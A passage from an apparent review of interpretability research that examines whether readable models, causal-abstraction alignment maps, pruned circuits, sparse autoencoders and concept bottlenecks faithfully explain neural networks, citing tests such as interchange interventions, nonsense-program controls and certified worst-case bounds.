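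The swaps also don't test the meaning of the sentence. When a classifier answered "yes" to whether a picture showed a storm, the explanation was "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier may rely on a shortcut. It might, but their proof that the explainer matches the classifier requires the language model and the converter to pass the classifier's internal representation through unchanged. The scores for every word in the vocabulary could carry that information regardless of what the sentence means. Giving the classifier a color version of the picture would be a better test of the shortcut.

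### Supervising with labeled concepts

A researcher who has no program may still have a list of relevant concepts. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) adds a concept layer and a new output head to a frozen network. Each concept has its own vector, which is close to zero when the concept is absent, and the head calculates the output from these vectors alone. The supervision comes from labels that record which concepts are present in each training example.

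Four alignment losses compare the head's output before and after an edit to the concept vectors. Let h(0) be the output when every vector is zero, and let Y be the correct output. Δⱼ is the change from h(0) when only concept j has its actual vector, and Δ is the change when all concepts do. Dⱼ is the change when an absent concept j receives the vector it would have if present. This vector comes from a separate model that learns what each concept's vectors look like.

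| Loss | Formula, averaged over examples | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Σ ‖Dⱼ‖² over absent concepts | An absent concept that can affect the output |
| Sufficiency | ‖h(0) + Σ Δⱼ − Y‖², summing over present concepts | Present concepts that don't add up to the correct output |
| Independence | ‖Δ − Σ Δⱼ‖², summing over all concepts | Effects that depend on combinations of concepts |
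| Presence | Σ max(0, β‖Δ‖ − ‖Δⱼ‖)² over present concepts | A present concept that has less than an equal share of the effect |

In the last row, β is 1 divided by the number of present concepts.

These losses conflict if the head always adds up the concepts' separate effects. Inserting "climb" into an example where the aircraft is diving would then change the output by climb's usual effect, so the necessity loss could be zero only if climb never had an effect. The head can avoid this by adding up effects for combinations that occur in the data and ignoring the extra concept in other combinations.

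Rountree and colleagues measured how much of the effect on the output came from concepts that were present. Their tasks were flying behind another aircraft, playing a driving game, and identifying birds.

| Task | Earlier concept model | New design, no alignment losses | New design with alignment losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 50.0% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| Driving | 33.1% | 87.5% | 89.8% |
| Birds | 41.6% | 91.3% | not tested |

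On aircraft and driving, the earlier models scored the same as if the effect were spread evenly over all the concepts, even though they recognised the concepts at least 90% of the time. Most of the improvement came from the new design rather than the losses, whose gains on both tasks were small enough that the 95% intervals overlap. In the driving game, the new design's error in copying the expert's actions was 28 times the earlier model's, though both could finish the track. As with wrapper boxes, the concepts explain the new head's decisions, not necessarily those of the frozen network.

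### The algorithmic alignment gap

Engineers sometimes design a network so that each layer corresponds to one step of a known algorithm. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, point out that the layers may keep that structure after training while the learned weights no longer carry out the algorithm. They call this the algorithmic alignment gap. Someone who reads only the network's diagram would not notice the gap, because the diagram still looks like the algorithm.

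Their remedy is to set the weights so that the network performs the algorithm exactly, then train it on real data without letting the weights move far. They add a penalty to the task loss:

λ × ‖Θ − Θ₀‖²

A small learning rate can have a similar effect to limiting the distance between the current weights, Θ, and the starting weights, Θ₀. If small weight changes have only small effects on the outputs, the bound on the difference between training and test error provably grows in proportion to the distance allowed and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. Halving the distance would therefore give about the same bound with a quarter of the examples.

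Zhang and colleagues tested this on four image collections, including textures and satellite photographs. They started with the scattering transform, which applies filters that respond to stripes of different widths and angles, takes the size of each response, repeats both steps, and averages over the image. They then adjusted it by training. When training images were very scarce, the adjusted network was more accurate than the fixed algorithm, the same network with random starting weights, and a design that keeps the filters fixed and adds trainable layers. With more data, the fixed-filter design became more accurate on MinC-2500, the collection least like textures. On the other three collections, the adjusted network was the best or close to the best.

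After training, the texture network's filters still looked like the original ones, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the network still performs the algorithm. In the "p and q" network, a single update moved the weights by only about 5% of their overall size, yet it changed the result of 6 swaps in 32. Interchange interventions on the trained texture network would show more directly whether it had kept the algorithm's steps.

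### When the algorithm is unknown or wrong

Every method that uses a program requires someone to already know a suitable one. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* lists this as a limit even when testing networks that are already trained, because the researcher must propose an algorithm before studying the network and can only work on tasks that someone can fully specify. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) explores an alternative in which a network learns to predict the effects of interventions on its own parts, without a causal model from the researcher.

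If the program already solves the whole task from the raw input, the network is usually unnecessary. The method is more useful when people understand only part of the task. In the digit puzzle, for example, the rule for choosing a digit is easy to write down, but a rule for reading handwriting is not.

Training a network to match a wrong program can teach it to store information outside the neurons assigned to hold it. Suppose a, b and c are prices, and a customer gets 1 off the total when a + b is more than 7. The programmer forgets the discount, so the causal model is still (a + b) + c. The assigned neurons hold 8 and c is 3 both for the input (4, 4, 3) and in the earlier swap, but the target is 10 in the real data and 11 for the swap.

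The network can meet both demands by keeping a spare copy of a + b in unassigned neurons and applying the discount only when this matches the copy in the assigned neurons. The copies match on every ordinary input, so the network outputs the right price. After a swap they usually differ, so the network omits the discount, as the program does. If the prices are random digits from 0 to 9, interchange intervention accuracy would be about 95%, although the program gives the wrong total for 64% of ordinary purchases. The strictness loss would penalise the spare copy, but without that copy the network would have to give up either the discount or its agreement with the program. Comparing the program with real prices before training would reveal the mistake much more easily.

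Rountree and colleagues tested faulty supervision in separate runs. With 10% of the concept labels wrong, the share of the effect from present concepts fell from 97.3% to 71.6% on the aircraft task and from 75.3% to 61.8% on the driving task. The models still recognized the concepts about as accurately, so the usual accuracy check would not have revealed the damage. Labeling only a tenth of the data did much less harm, so a small set of careful labels seems better than a large set with errors. Leaving out one of the aircraft concepts lowered the share to between 79.9% and 94.6%, depending on the concept.

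Sometimes several programs each describe a network only partly. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 Small in the ordinary way to add three numbers from 1 to 10, then compared its layers with seven candidate programs, expressed as causal models. The network had not added anything up to layer 4, and it had the complete sum by layer 11. Between those layers, no program that added two of the numbers first was fully accurate. The one that started with the first two numbers came closest, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right. The program that computed the sum in one step had perfect interchange intervention accuracy at every layer, but it doesn't show the order of the additions.

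Pîslar and colleagues described the network better by using different causal models for different inputs, but their explanation became less accurate as they tried to cover more inputs. Training the network to follow (a + b) + c would replace the mixture with a single order of addition. That might make the network easier to read, but the program would describe the retrained network, not how the original one added.

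## Does a low alignment loss show that two models compute the same way?

The network with the forgotten discount would pass about 95% of swap tests even though it follows a different pricing rule from its program. The alignment loss can be low despite such mismatches, partly because it is an average.

### What an average leaves out

A readable model can leave out a feature that accounts for 1% of the variance in a dense model's activations and still have a normalised error of only 0.01. A bridge could lose the quotation-mark signal in the same way.

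KL divergence can hide rare events in the same way. Suppose that on one token in 1,000, the black box gives one continuation a probability of 100% and the readable model gives it 0.67%. The divergence on that token is ln(1/0.0067), or about 5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the models agree perfectly on the other 999 tokens, the average is 5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.005. Two models that differ slightly on every token, one giving an option 50% and the other 55%, have about the same average. So the average doesn't show whether the models differ slightly everywhere or completely on one token in 1,000. Fixing the rare failure would lower the training loss by only 0.005, so training puts little pressure on the readable model to fix it.

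Safety reviewers often care most about how a model handles inputs that are rare in ordinary text, such as a request for help with a weapon or a password it finds in a file. A fault that appears in one conversation in 10,000 still occurs 100 times a day in a service with a million conversations a day. If the fault needs a trigger that turns up once in a million tokens, a test on 100,000 random tokens has about a 90% chance of never including the trigger. As with surrogates, it helps to report separate figures for the inputs that matter to the reviewer and to list the worst tokens, but only if the test data contain the failure.

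### Programs that fit some of the inputs

Interchange intervention accuracy is also an average. If 70% of swaps succeed, the program might describe the network correctly on most inputs, or it might be very misleading. Pîslar and colleagues try to solve this problem by dividing the inputs among programs, so that each program has to explain only the inputs it fits.

They score every pair of inputs under each program. Either input can be the base, so each pair allows two swaps and scores 0, 0.5 or 1. For each program, a simple algorithm then collects as many inputs as it can while keeping the average score above a chosen threshold. The leftover inputs go to a trivial program with no intermediate steps, which always scores 100% because it doesn't describe how the network gets its answer. The strength of an explanation is the share of inputs that don't go to the trivial program.

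One test used GPT-2 Small, trained on 64 logic expressions such as "not (not true and false)". When every swap had to succeed, the individual programs described covered half of the inputs or fewer, while combinations of programs covered 75% or 88%. When only 80% of swaps had to succeed, every individual program covered all the inputs. A program can therefore meet the 80% threshold on every input but hold exactly on no more than half of them.

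Reporting strength and accuracy together is less misleading than reporting one number. But the algorithm assigns inputs based on which swaps worked, and it uses every possible input, so none are left to test the division. The result is closer to a record of where each program happened to succeed than to a rule for predicting which program the network will follow.

### Maps that can fit anything

The trivial program scores well because it specifies nothing about how the network computes. A detailed program can get an equally good and equally uninformative score if researchers allow too much freedom in how they match it to the network.

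Most networks spread information over many neurons, so swapping a few neurons seldom works unless someone trained the network for it. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the network's hidden state in new coordinates. The map is normally a rotation, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of neurons. Researchers swap some of the new coordinates between two inputs, convert the result back and run the rest of the network. In the usual method, distributed alignment search, they freeze the network and train the map until the network's outputs after each swap match the program's.

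Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect match exists between any network and any program that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer gives each input a different hidden state, so no information about the input disappears.
- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
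- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the program's variables.
- The network already solves the task.

These conditions are not demanding. The paper shows that transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second, assuming unlimited numerical precision. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

The adding example shows why the theorem is true. Suppose a network computes b + c first, and we test it against a program that computes a + b first. If we replace the program's a + b for the input (1, 2, 3) with its value for (4, 4, 0), the program outputs 8 + 3 = 11, so the network should output 11 after the matching swap. The map splits the network's hidden state into one part that supposedly holds a + b and another that holds the rest, and it can make each part carry information about the input it came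 from. After the swap, the two parts come from different inputs. No single input produces this mixture, so the network's ordinary behavior doesn't determine which hidden state the map should convert it to. The map can therefore convert it to any hidden state, including one that makes the network output 11. When both parts come from the same input, the map returns the original state and the network adds correctly by itself. The network passes every swap without ever computing a + b, because the map works like a lookup table of the program's answers.

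The theorem only guarantees that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one, using a small reversible neural network as the flexible map. In one task, a three-layer network had to decide whether two pairs of objects match in the same way, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. With rotations, swaps worked well in the early layers and much worse in the third, which looks like evidence about where the network does its comparisons. With the flexible map, swaps worked almost perfectly in every layer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each of the program's variables is.

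The language models had to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The program had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. In the Pythia family, only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet the flexible map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models of every size before training, when their weights were random. The untrained models cannot do the task, so they break the theorem's last condition, and the ability must have come from the map.

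One program for the matching task stayed at about 50% under every map, which the team attributes to the size of the flexible map. The flexible map also did badly on test sentences when they used different names from the training sentences.

The theorem does not cover rotations or other linear maps. On the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. That is a good reason to trust the linear map more, but its score sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so the map may also have added some ability of its own. Sutter and colleagues admit that they have no formal argument for preferring linear maps. They advise researchers to use them when they have reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly, and otherwise to weigh a map's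 accuracy against its complexity.

Bridges are relatively safe, since each uses a matrix and a cutoff. But the sparse model is also trained to fit, so it and the bridge together have more freedom than a matrix alone.

### Is a perfect match an explanation?

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) compares the theorem to an old puzzle in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if the definition of computing is loose enough, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and are even inclined to accept the loose definition. Someone who has the map can control the network in the program's terms, changing any one variable while the others stay fixed.

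They argue that not every such match is a good explanation, because people usually want to know what a system will do in cases nobody has examined. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces. If the child has learned the general rule, it should also work for arrows pointing up and down. A map that behaves like a lookup table for shapes and faces gives no prediction about arrows.

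As evidence that some maps do better than others, Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle variants of a task. In one variant, a model that judges whether a price lies between two numbers might receive the price in Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues also write that nobody knows of a pretrained large language model that stores one of these variables non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues, however, cite several papers as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly.

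This reply preserves causal abstraction as a theory, but it also means that a perfect alignment score under an unrestricted map is no reason to believe that the program explains the network. Evidence for that has to come from predictions about new cases.

### Linear maps can mislead too

Restricting the map to linear functions does not remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can join two unrelated parts of a network and make them look like one mechanism.

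Suppose a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects, and we add a neuron that records the subject's gender but connects to nothing afterwards, so the model behaves as before. We then compare the model with a nonsense program that outputs "is" after a masculine subject and "are" after a feminine one. Suppose the gender neuron's value is −2 for "the man next to the counter" and +2 for "the woman next to the counter", while the value along the direction that controls the verb is −1, meaning singular, for both. The alignment map uses the diagonal between the two directions as its coordinate. Copying the woman's position on the diagonal into the man's sentence adds 2 to both values. This changes the verb value from −1 to +1, so the model outputs "are", as the nonsense program would, even though the gender neuron has no effect on the model's output.

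The team proves that an invertible linear map can do this if one direction separates the inputs cleanly, another steers the output, and the inputs cluster tightly enough relative to the distance to the steering threshold. Under stricter conditions, a rotation can also do it.

They then found two real examples. In Pythia-1b, a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates made the gender of the subject control the number of the verb. A plain rotation had a weaker and less consistent effect. The second example is more worrying because the program was a reasonable guess. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a published benchmark had suggested that it might use a variable for carrying the one. If it does, giving 27 + 64 the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not find such a variable, but the slightly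 more flexible map could.

Sutter and colleagues tested the two-dimensional plane identified with the map by moving the hidden state around it and recording how the answer changed. The hidden states for sums with and without a carry were far apart along one diagonal, but moving along the other diagonal raised or lowered the answer by 10. In a genuine case, ordinary subject-verb agreement, the hidden states for singular and plural sentences already sat in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. Removing the carry plane from Llama lowered its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. The team calls this strong evidence that addition does not depend on the plane, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Llama might still store a carry in some non-linear form.

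Researchers disagree about when to call such a result an illusion. Makelov and colleagues described swaps that work by using directions the network ignores. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that intuitive and desirable explanations can also fit that definition of an illusion. *Parasite Features* avoids part of this dispute by starting from a program that nobody thinks describes the network. Its conclusion about the carry is less certain, because a carry and a change of 10 in the answer are related.

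### Inputs the comparison never covered

A map or a readable model can also genuinely match the network on every input in the sample but differ from it on other inputs. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) notes that the distribution on which researchers learn an abstraction affects how well it generalises.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained tiny two-layer transformers to close brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. They then simplified the second layer's attention using common interpretability methods, such as keeping only the strongest few directions in its keys and queries.

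With as few as 4 of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often differed from it. This is probably because the strongest directions captured coarse facts, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, while the original needed finer detail for new patterns. As with the 1% feature in the averaging example, a feature can account for little variance because it is rare in the training data and still be essential on new inputs.

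Another simplification made each token attend only to its best match. It approximated the original network accurately on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better, so someone studying it would have overestimated the network. There was also a gap in slightly larger models trained on Java code, whose simplified versions matched them less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for tasks that need precision, such as repeating a name from earlier in the code. In one attention head that does this copying, agreement was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. There was no clear gap for deeply nested Java, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

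These models are very small by current standards, and each test simplified only one component. The simplified versions also came directly from the network's activations. A separately trained readable model has less in common with the black box, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to generalise better.

### Replacement networks under attack

Researchers now more often study large models through sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations, and transcoders, which approximate an MLP block. They then label the features and treat them as an explanation of what the model is doing. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, call both interpretable replacement networks and test whether they still closely match the model when the input changes slightly.

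Researchers compared the 20 most active features before and after three kinds of paraphrase in nine replacement networks for five families of open models, including GPT-2, Gemma and Llama. They measured overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. After one word was changed to a synonym, the average overlap was between 0.37 and 0.79, so roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 features stayed in the top 20. After a full rephrasing, it was between 0.13 and 0.54, or roughly 5 to 14 features.

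Those figures exaggerate how much the wording matters. The pair drew a box around the activations that the paraphrases produced and searched inside it for the point that changed the features most, which need not correspond to any sentence. In their leading example, a request about how to "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment, all four features with biological labels vanished at a point the search had found, not simply because "someone" became "somebody". GPT-2 also changed its own next-word prediction for 21% of the one-word paraphrases, so some changes in the features may correctly reflect changes in the model.

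Their main contribution is a way to bound the worst-case error instead of the average. They call a replacement δ-equivalent to the original on a region if no coordinate of its output differs from the original's by more than δ anywhere in the region. They prove that their algorithm is sound for box-shaped regions, meaning that if it certifies a value of δ, the replacement is δ-equivalent to the original throughout the box. The algorithm tracks ranges of values through the original block and the replacement. These ranges always contain the true values but can be wider than necessary, so the algorithm can fail to certify a bound that is true. Its running time scales with the number of features times the square of the model's width, which for GPT-2 is 32 times less than a naive version would need.

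A certified δ limits the error on every input in the box, including rare inputs that barely affect an average loss. So far, most of the bounds have been too large to be reassuring. For the sparse autoencoder in an early layer of GPT-2, δ was below 1, which is about how far the model's own activations move when the input is paraphrased. In later layers, both δ and the errors found by attacks were larger, so a loose algorithm explains the increase in δ only partly, at most.

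Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the worst case, which cut the certified bound by about 90%. The median bound was still about 50, although the boxes typically reached only 0.69 from their centers. The retrained autoencoder used 14 features per input instead of 74, which makes it easier to read, but it reconstructed ordinary activations slightly worse. Only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to survive at every point in the box.

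The guarantee covers one layer at a time. Extending it to a whole model would require each layer's box to contain every output the previous layer can produce, and the layer-6 boxes are about five times too small for that. The theorem also covers only outputs, so even with δ at zero, the replacement could compute the same values as the block by a different method, like the two programs that add the numbers from 1 to n.

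### Tests that a false match would fail

A test is informative only if a wrong explanation would probably fail it. Suppose a correct program passes a test 95% of the time and a wrong one passes 90% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the program is correct by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, which barely changes them. If wrong programs pass only 5% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 19. The size of an alignment loss therefore matters less than how often a wrong program would score as well.

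The easiest check is to run the same procedure on something that should not align, such as a network with random weights. The flexible map scored 100% on untrained Pythia models, so its 100% on trained ones is uninformative. Another control is a nonsense program, like the one that ties verbs to gender. Ladner and Althoff cite work by Heap and colleagues that found the same problem in sparse autoencoders, where those trained on random networks got automated labeling scores similar to those trained on real ones. If a part of the network supposedly carries a variable, removing it should also reduce the network's performance more than removing a random part of the same size.

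Held-out interventions help test an alignment if they differ in kind from the ones used in training. The flexible map would have scored very well on a random split of the name sentences, but it did poorly when they were split by name. For bridges, the natural test is a run that switches between the models two or three times, because the training penalties use only single switches.

Testing on shifted inputs is most useful where the explanation leads to a surprising prediction. Gao and colleagues predicted from a sparse circuit that a model would close long nested lists wrongly, and it did. Friedman and colleagues' results suggest focusing on precise tasks, such as copying names and matching brackets, because an average over ordinary code can hide differences between the models on those tasks.

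It also helps to choose the family of maps before seeing the scores, and to report how accuracy changes as the map becomes more complex. If a match appears only with an eight-layer map, it is probably due mostly to the map. A match that needs only a rotation deserves more confidence, but given the results in *Parasite Features*, it still needs a control.

Two simple controls could test the edits that Gao and colleagues carried from a sparse model into a dense one. One would move an unrelated channel by the same amount and check that the dense model still closes the string with the same quotation mark. The other would train a bridge to an early version of the dense model that had not yet learned to close strings. If the sparse model's quotation-mark channel appeared to control that version too, the mechanism would be coming from the bridge.

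## Is the glass-box model's account of itself true?

The controls in the previous section test whether a glass-box model matches a black box. Two models can pass every control even if the people using the glass box misunderstand it, and those people will then apply the same misunderstanding to the black box.

A three-question decision tree can hardly be a false account of the model, because the tree on the page is the entire computation. The glass boxes that researchers pair with large networks are too big to read whole, so people rely on a shorter account. For a weight-sparse transformer, the account is a circuit that a search algorithm has extracted from the full model. For a concept bottleneck model, it is a list of named concepts and their scores. The full model may not do the task the way the circuit does, and a concept's score may reflect information that its name leaves out.

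### Circuits for a task the model never learned

In February 2026, Jacob Drori repeated the OpenAI comparison of circuit sizes and also looked for the first of these faults. He pruned his story models, searching for the smallest set of parts that could still do each of three tasks. In the pronoun task, a model reads something like "when Rita ran home," and must continue with "she". In the name task, it reads something like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" and must continue with "him", which refers to the first name. In the third task, it chooses between a full stop and a question mark.

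Drori set the pruned parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Setting them to zero gave much smaller circuits at the same error in almost every comparison.

The circuits looked convincing. In one circuit for the name task, a node in the second attention block is positive when the first name is female and negative when it is male, and it lowers the probability of "him". The block attends most to the start of the sentence, so the first name counts for more than the second. From this circuit alone, a reader would conclude that the model finds the first name and matches its gender.

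Drori then ran the search on a nonsense version of the pronoun task, in which the "correct" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Training on stories would not teach a model this pattern. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with an error below 0.05, which corresponds to a typical probability of over 95% on the nonsense answer. The ordinary pronoun task needs about 10 nodes for a similar error. Drori found that difference somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few.

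The result is less surprising given how many circuits the search can choose from. In a model with 10,000 nodes, there are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to pick 30. For almost any simple behavior, some of those sets will produce it once everything else is switched off. Earlier researchers had similarly found that an image model with random weights could perform well if the right parts of it were switched off. A small circuit that does a task is therefore weak evidence that the full model does the task that way, and nobody knows in advance how small the true circuit should be.

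### What pruning changed

Some of the circuits for the proper tasks also misrepresented the full model. In one pronoun circuit, all the attention nodes belong to a single attention head (one of several units in a block that attend independently). In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last word back to the name. The pruned circuit leaves out this step because it has no nodes for choosing where to attend, so the head spreads its attention evenly over the sentence. The circuit still gets the answer because the few values the head copies are large on names and close to zero on every other word.

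Individual nodes also changed their meaning. Drori compared the same nodes before and after pruning:

| Node | In the pruned circuit | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Name task, first layer | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Name task, second attention block | Its value at the last word gives the gender of the first name | Its value at the last word does not depend on the first name |
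| Question task, second MLP block | Negative on questions and near zero otherwise | Its value at the last word does not show whether the sentence is a question |

A node adds up signals from other nodes, so removing some of those signals can change what the total means. Suppose a node receives +3 for any name and −3 for a female name. In the full model, its total is +3 on male names and 0 on female ones. If pruning removes the first signal, the total becomes 0 on male names and −3 on female ones, which is the pattern in the first row. Someone who labels the node from the pruned circuit will then look for the wrong effect in the full model.

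The most worrying test concerned new inputs. Drori pruned on name-task prompts in which the two people always had opposite genders. On these prompts, a circuit can always be right either by matching the gender of the first name, which is the proper rule, or by outputting the opposite of the second name's gender. The rules differ when both people have the same gender, as in "when Leo was at the store, Peter urged", where the second rule wrongly gives "her".

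The full model, with 3,072 channels, completed 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts correctly, so it must mostly follow the proper rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 runs that reached a low enough error. Many of the 77 circuits assigned near-zero probability to the right answer on same-gender prompts, because they contained only the wrong rule. A researcher who pruned once, got one of these circuits and interpreted it correctly would predict, wrongly, that the full model fails on same-gender prompts.

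Other runs with the same settings found circuits that did generalise. A researcher cannot tell from a single circuit's size or error whether it generalises.

### The layer-norm loophole

Layer normalisation causes part of the trouble. Before a transformer turns its final list of numbers into probabilities, it divides each number by the list's overall magnitude. This keeps the numbers in a stable range when the whole model runs. After pruning, the magnitude is much smaller, so the division scales up whatever remains.

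For example, suppose the full model's final list has a size of 10 and a component of 2 in the direction that makes "she" more likely. After the division, the push towards "she" is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. A pruned circuit might contribute only 0.2 in that direction before the division, but if its list has a size of 0.4, the push becomes 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5. The circuit is then more confident than the full model, even though it supplies only a tenth of the evidence.

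Drori confirmed that the final list was smaller in the pruned models. To stop the rescaling from compensating for this, he ran the full model first, saved the sizes it divided by, and made the pruned model divide by the same sizes. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same error, so some of the earlier circuits had been small only because the rescaling made up for what they lacked.

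Closing the loophole did not reliably make the circuits faithful. Circuits from the 3,072-channel model did better on same-gender prompts, but to Drori's surprise, circuits from a 1,024-channel model did worse. He had tuned the search settings once for each model and task and reused them for all 100 runs, so an unlucky choice of settings could explain some of the difference.

### Better tests of a circuit

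Drori limits his conclusion to the pruning method. A sparse model could have a simple, readable mechanism that this search fails to find, so his results don't show that sparse training is a bad idea. He mainly advises researchers to stop judging methods only by how small a circuit they find at a given error. His own switch from averages to zeros made the circuits smaller, and he suspects in hindsight that it also made them less faithful. With averages, the circuits for matching a pronoun to a name would have had about 100 nodes, many more than he had hoped for.

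Gao and colleagues acknowledged that averages are not a full answer either. Drori considers a stricter test, causal scrubbing, promising. The researcher writes down which differences between inputs matter to each part of the network, then replaces each part's activation with its value on another input that should be equivalent for that part. Suppose the claim is that a circuit of 10 nodes works out the gender of the name and nothing else matters. The researcher runs the model on "when Rita ran home," but gives the circuit's nodes their values from a sentence about Mia, and every other node its value from a randomly chosen sentence, perhaps one about Leo. If the claim is right, the model still predicts "she". If the model also uses nodes outside the circuit to identify the name, the values from Leo's sentence will disturb the prediction.

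The test should catch the wrong rule in the name task even without same-gender prompts. Someone who believes that rule will treat the first name as irrelevant and fill in its nodes from random sentences. Half of those sentences will have a first name of the other gender, and the full model's answer will often change with it. Drori worries that causal scrubbing may be too strict. Many incidental details in large models affect their output slightly, so a good explanation could fail because of details that nobody needs to understand.

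He also tried a simpler score. He ranked every node by how much the error rises when only that node is removed, then counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. All the circuits he examined scored badly, but many of the top-20 nodes missing from them were active on almost every input and had no obvious meaning. He suspects these nodes only keep the model's activations in their normal range, so he doesn't trust this score much.

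Another remedy is to change which parts the search switches off. Researchers using parameter decomposition, which splits weight matrices into simpler components, have had the same trouble when pruning. A search that always removes everything outside the circuit can find a set of removals whose effects happen to cancel in a way that gives the right answer. Removing random subsets of the outside parts makes this harder, because the circuit has to give the right answer whichever parts are missing. The nonsense circuit would fail if one of the subsets were empty, because that leaves the full model, which does not follow "Rita ran home," with "when".

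In a harsher version, an adversary chooses the subset that does the most damage. If it could choose a different subset for every input, it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise, so these researchers make it choose one subset for a whole batch of inputs.

Nobody seems to have repeated the main OpenAI comparison with any of these stricter searches. The finding that sparse models have circuits 16 times smaller therefore describes the smallest circuits the original search could find. The circuits that both kinds of model actually use could be larger, and the ratio could be different. Drori would also like to see similar checks on attribution graphs, a popular way of tracing features through large models. He expects these graphs to be more faithful, since their pruning does not aim directly at the right answer.

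### Explaining one weight at a time

The July 2026 study by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoids pruning for a task by testing, on ordinary text, a short rule that a language model has written for when each weight matters. To score a rule, the researchers compare three versions of the network. Removing a weight everywhere might raise the network's average error by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the rule applies might leave an excess error of 0.0002, so the rule recovers 80% of the loss. Restoring it only where the rule does not apply might leave 0.0009, a recovery of 10%. The score is

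score = min( recovery, 1 − recovery under the opposite rule )

which gives min(0.8, 0.9) = 0.8 here. A rule passes with a score of at least 0.75, provided that it applies to no more than half of the text. Without that limit, the rule "always" would recover everything and explain nothing. A rule that applied to a random half of the text would score about 0.5, so chance alone should rarely produce a pass.

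The pass rate depends heavily on which text the researchers use for scoring:

| Model | Same text the rule came from | One new stretch of text | Reliable over ten new stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

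The percentages are shares of nonzero weights sampled from the MLP blocks. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for interpretable weights, which matches none of the sparse models' columns, so the last column is the safest to quote. It is also the paper's headline rate.

On the text used to produce the rules, Pythia-70m looks about a third as readable as the sparse code model. Over ten new stretches of text, nearly all of Pythia's rules fail, while two fifths of the sparse model's rules that passed on the original text still pass. The sparse models' advantage is therefore real, but an explanation that hasn't been tested on new text deserves little trust in either kind of model.

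Weights with larger effects on error are easier to explain. Roughly a quarter of the sparse models' weights with the largest effects had reliable rules. Changing the language model that writes the rules moved the pass rates by as much as 30 percentage points. Stronger language models got higher pass rates, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

The figures are probably too low in one respect, because a rule can only be a short piece of Python code about nearby words and cannot express an idea like "this phrase refers to a person". A weight can therefore seem uninterpretable when the rules are just too simple to describe it. For example, one weight in the quotation-mark circuit lowers the probability of a closing mark while a string is still open. The best rule that could use only the current word scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes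 a string. When the rule could also use the previous eight words, the score rose to 0.83.

The study also shows how a reasonable label can leave out most of what a part of a model does. One neuron in Drori's sparse model responds strongly to words like "announced" and "whispered", so "speech-verb detector" is a fair name for it. It has 86 nonzero input weights. Among the 20 with the largest effects, some raise the neuron's value on speech verbs, some lower it on "thought" and "believed", and others respond to "would" and "could" or to commas and full stops, which the name doesn't suggest.

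The researchers did not test whether the rules survive a change in the kind of text.

### Concept scores that carry more than their names

A concept bottleneck model explains its output as a weighted sum of named concept scores. That sum is the computation itself, so nobody has to search for a circuit, but the explanation is true only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

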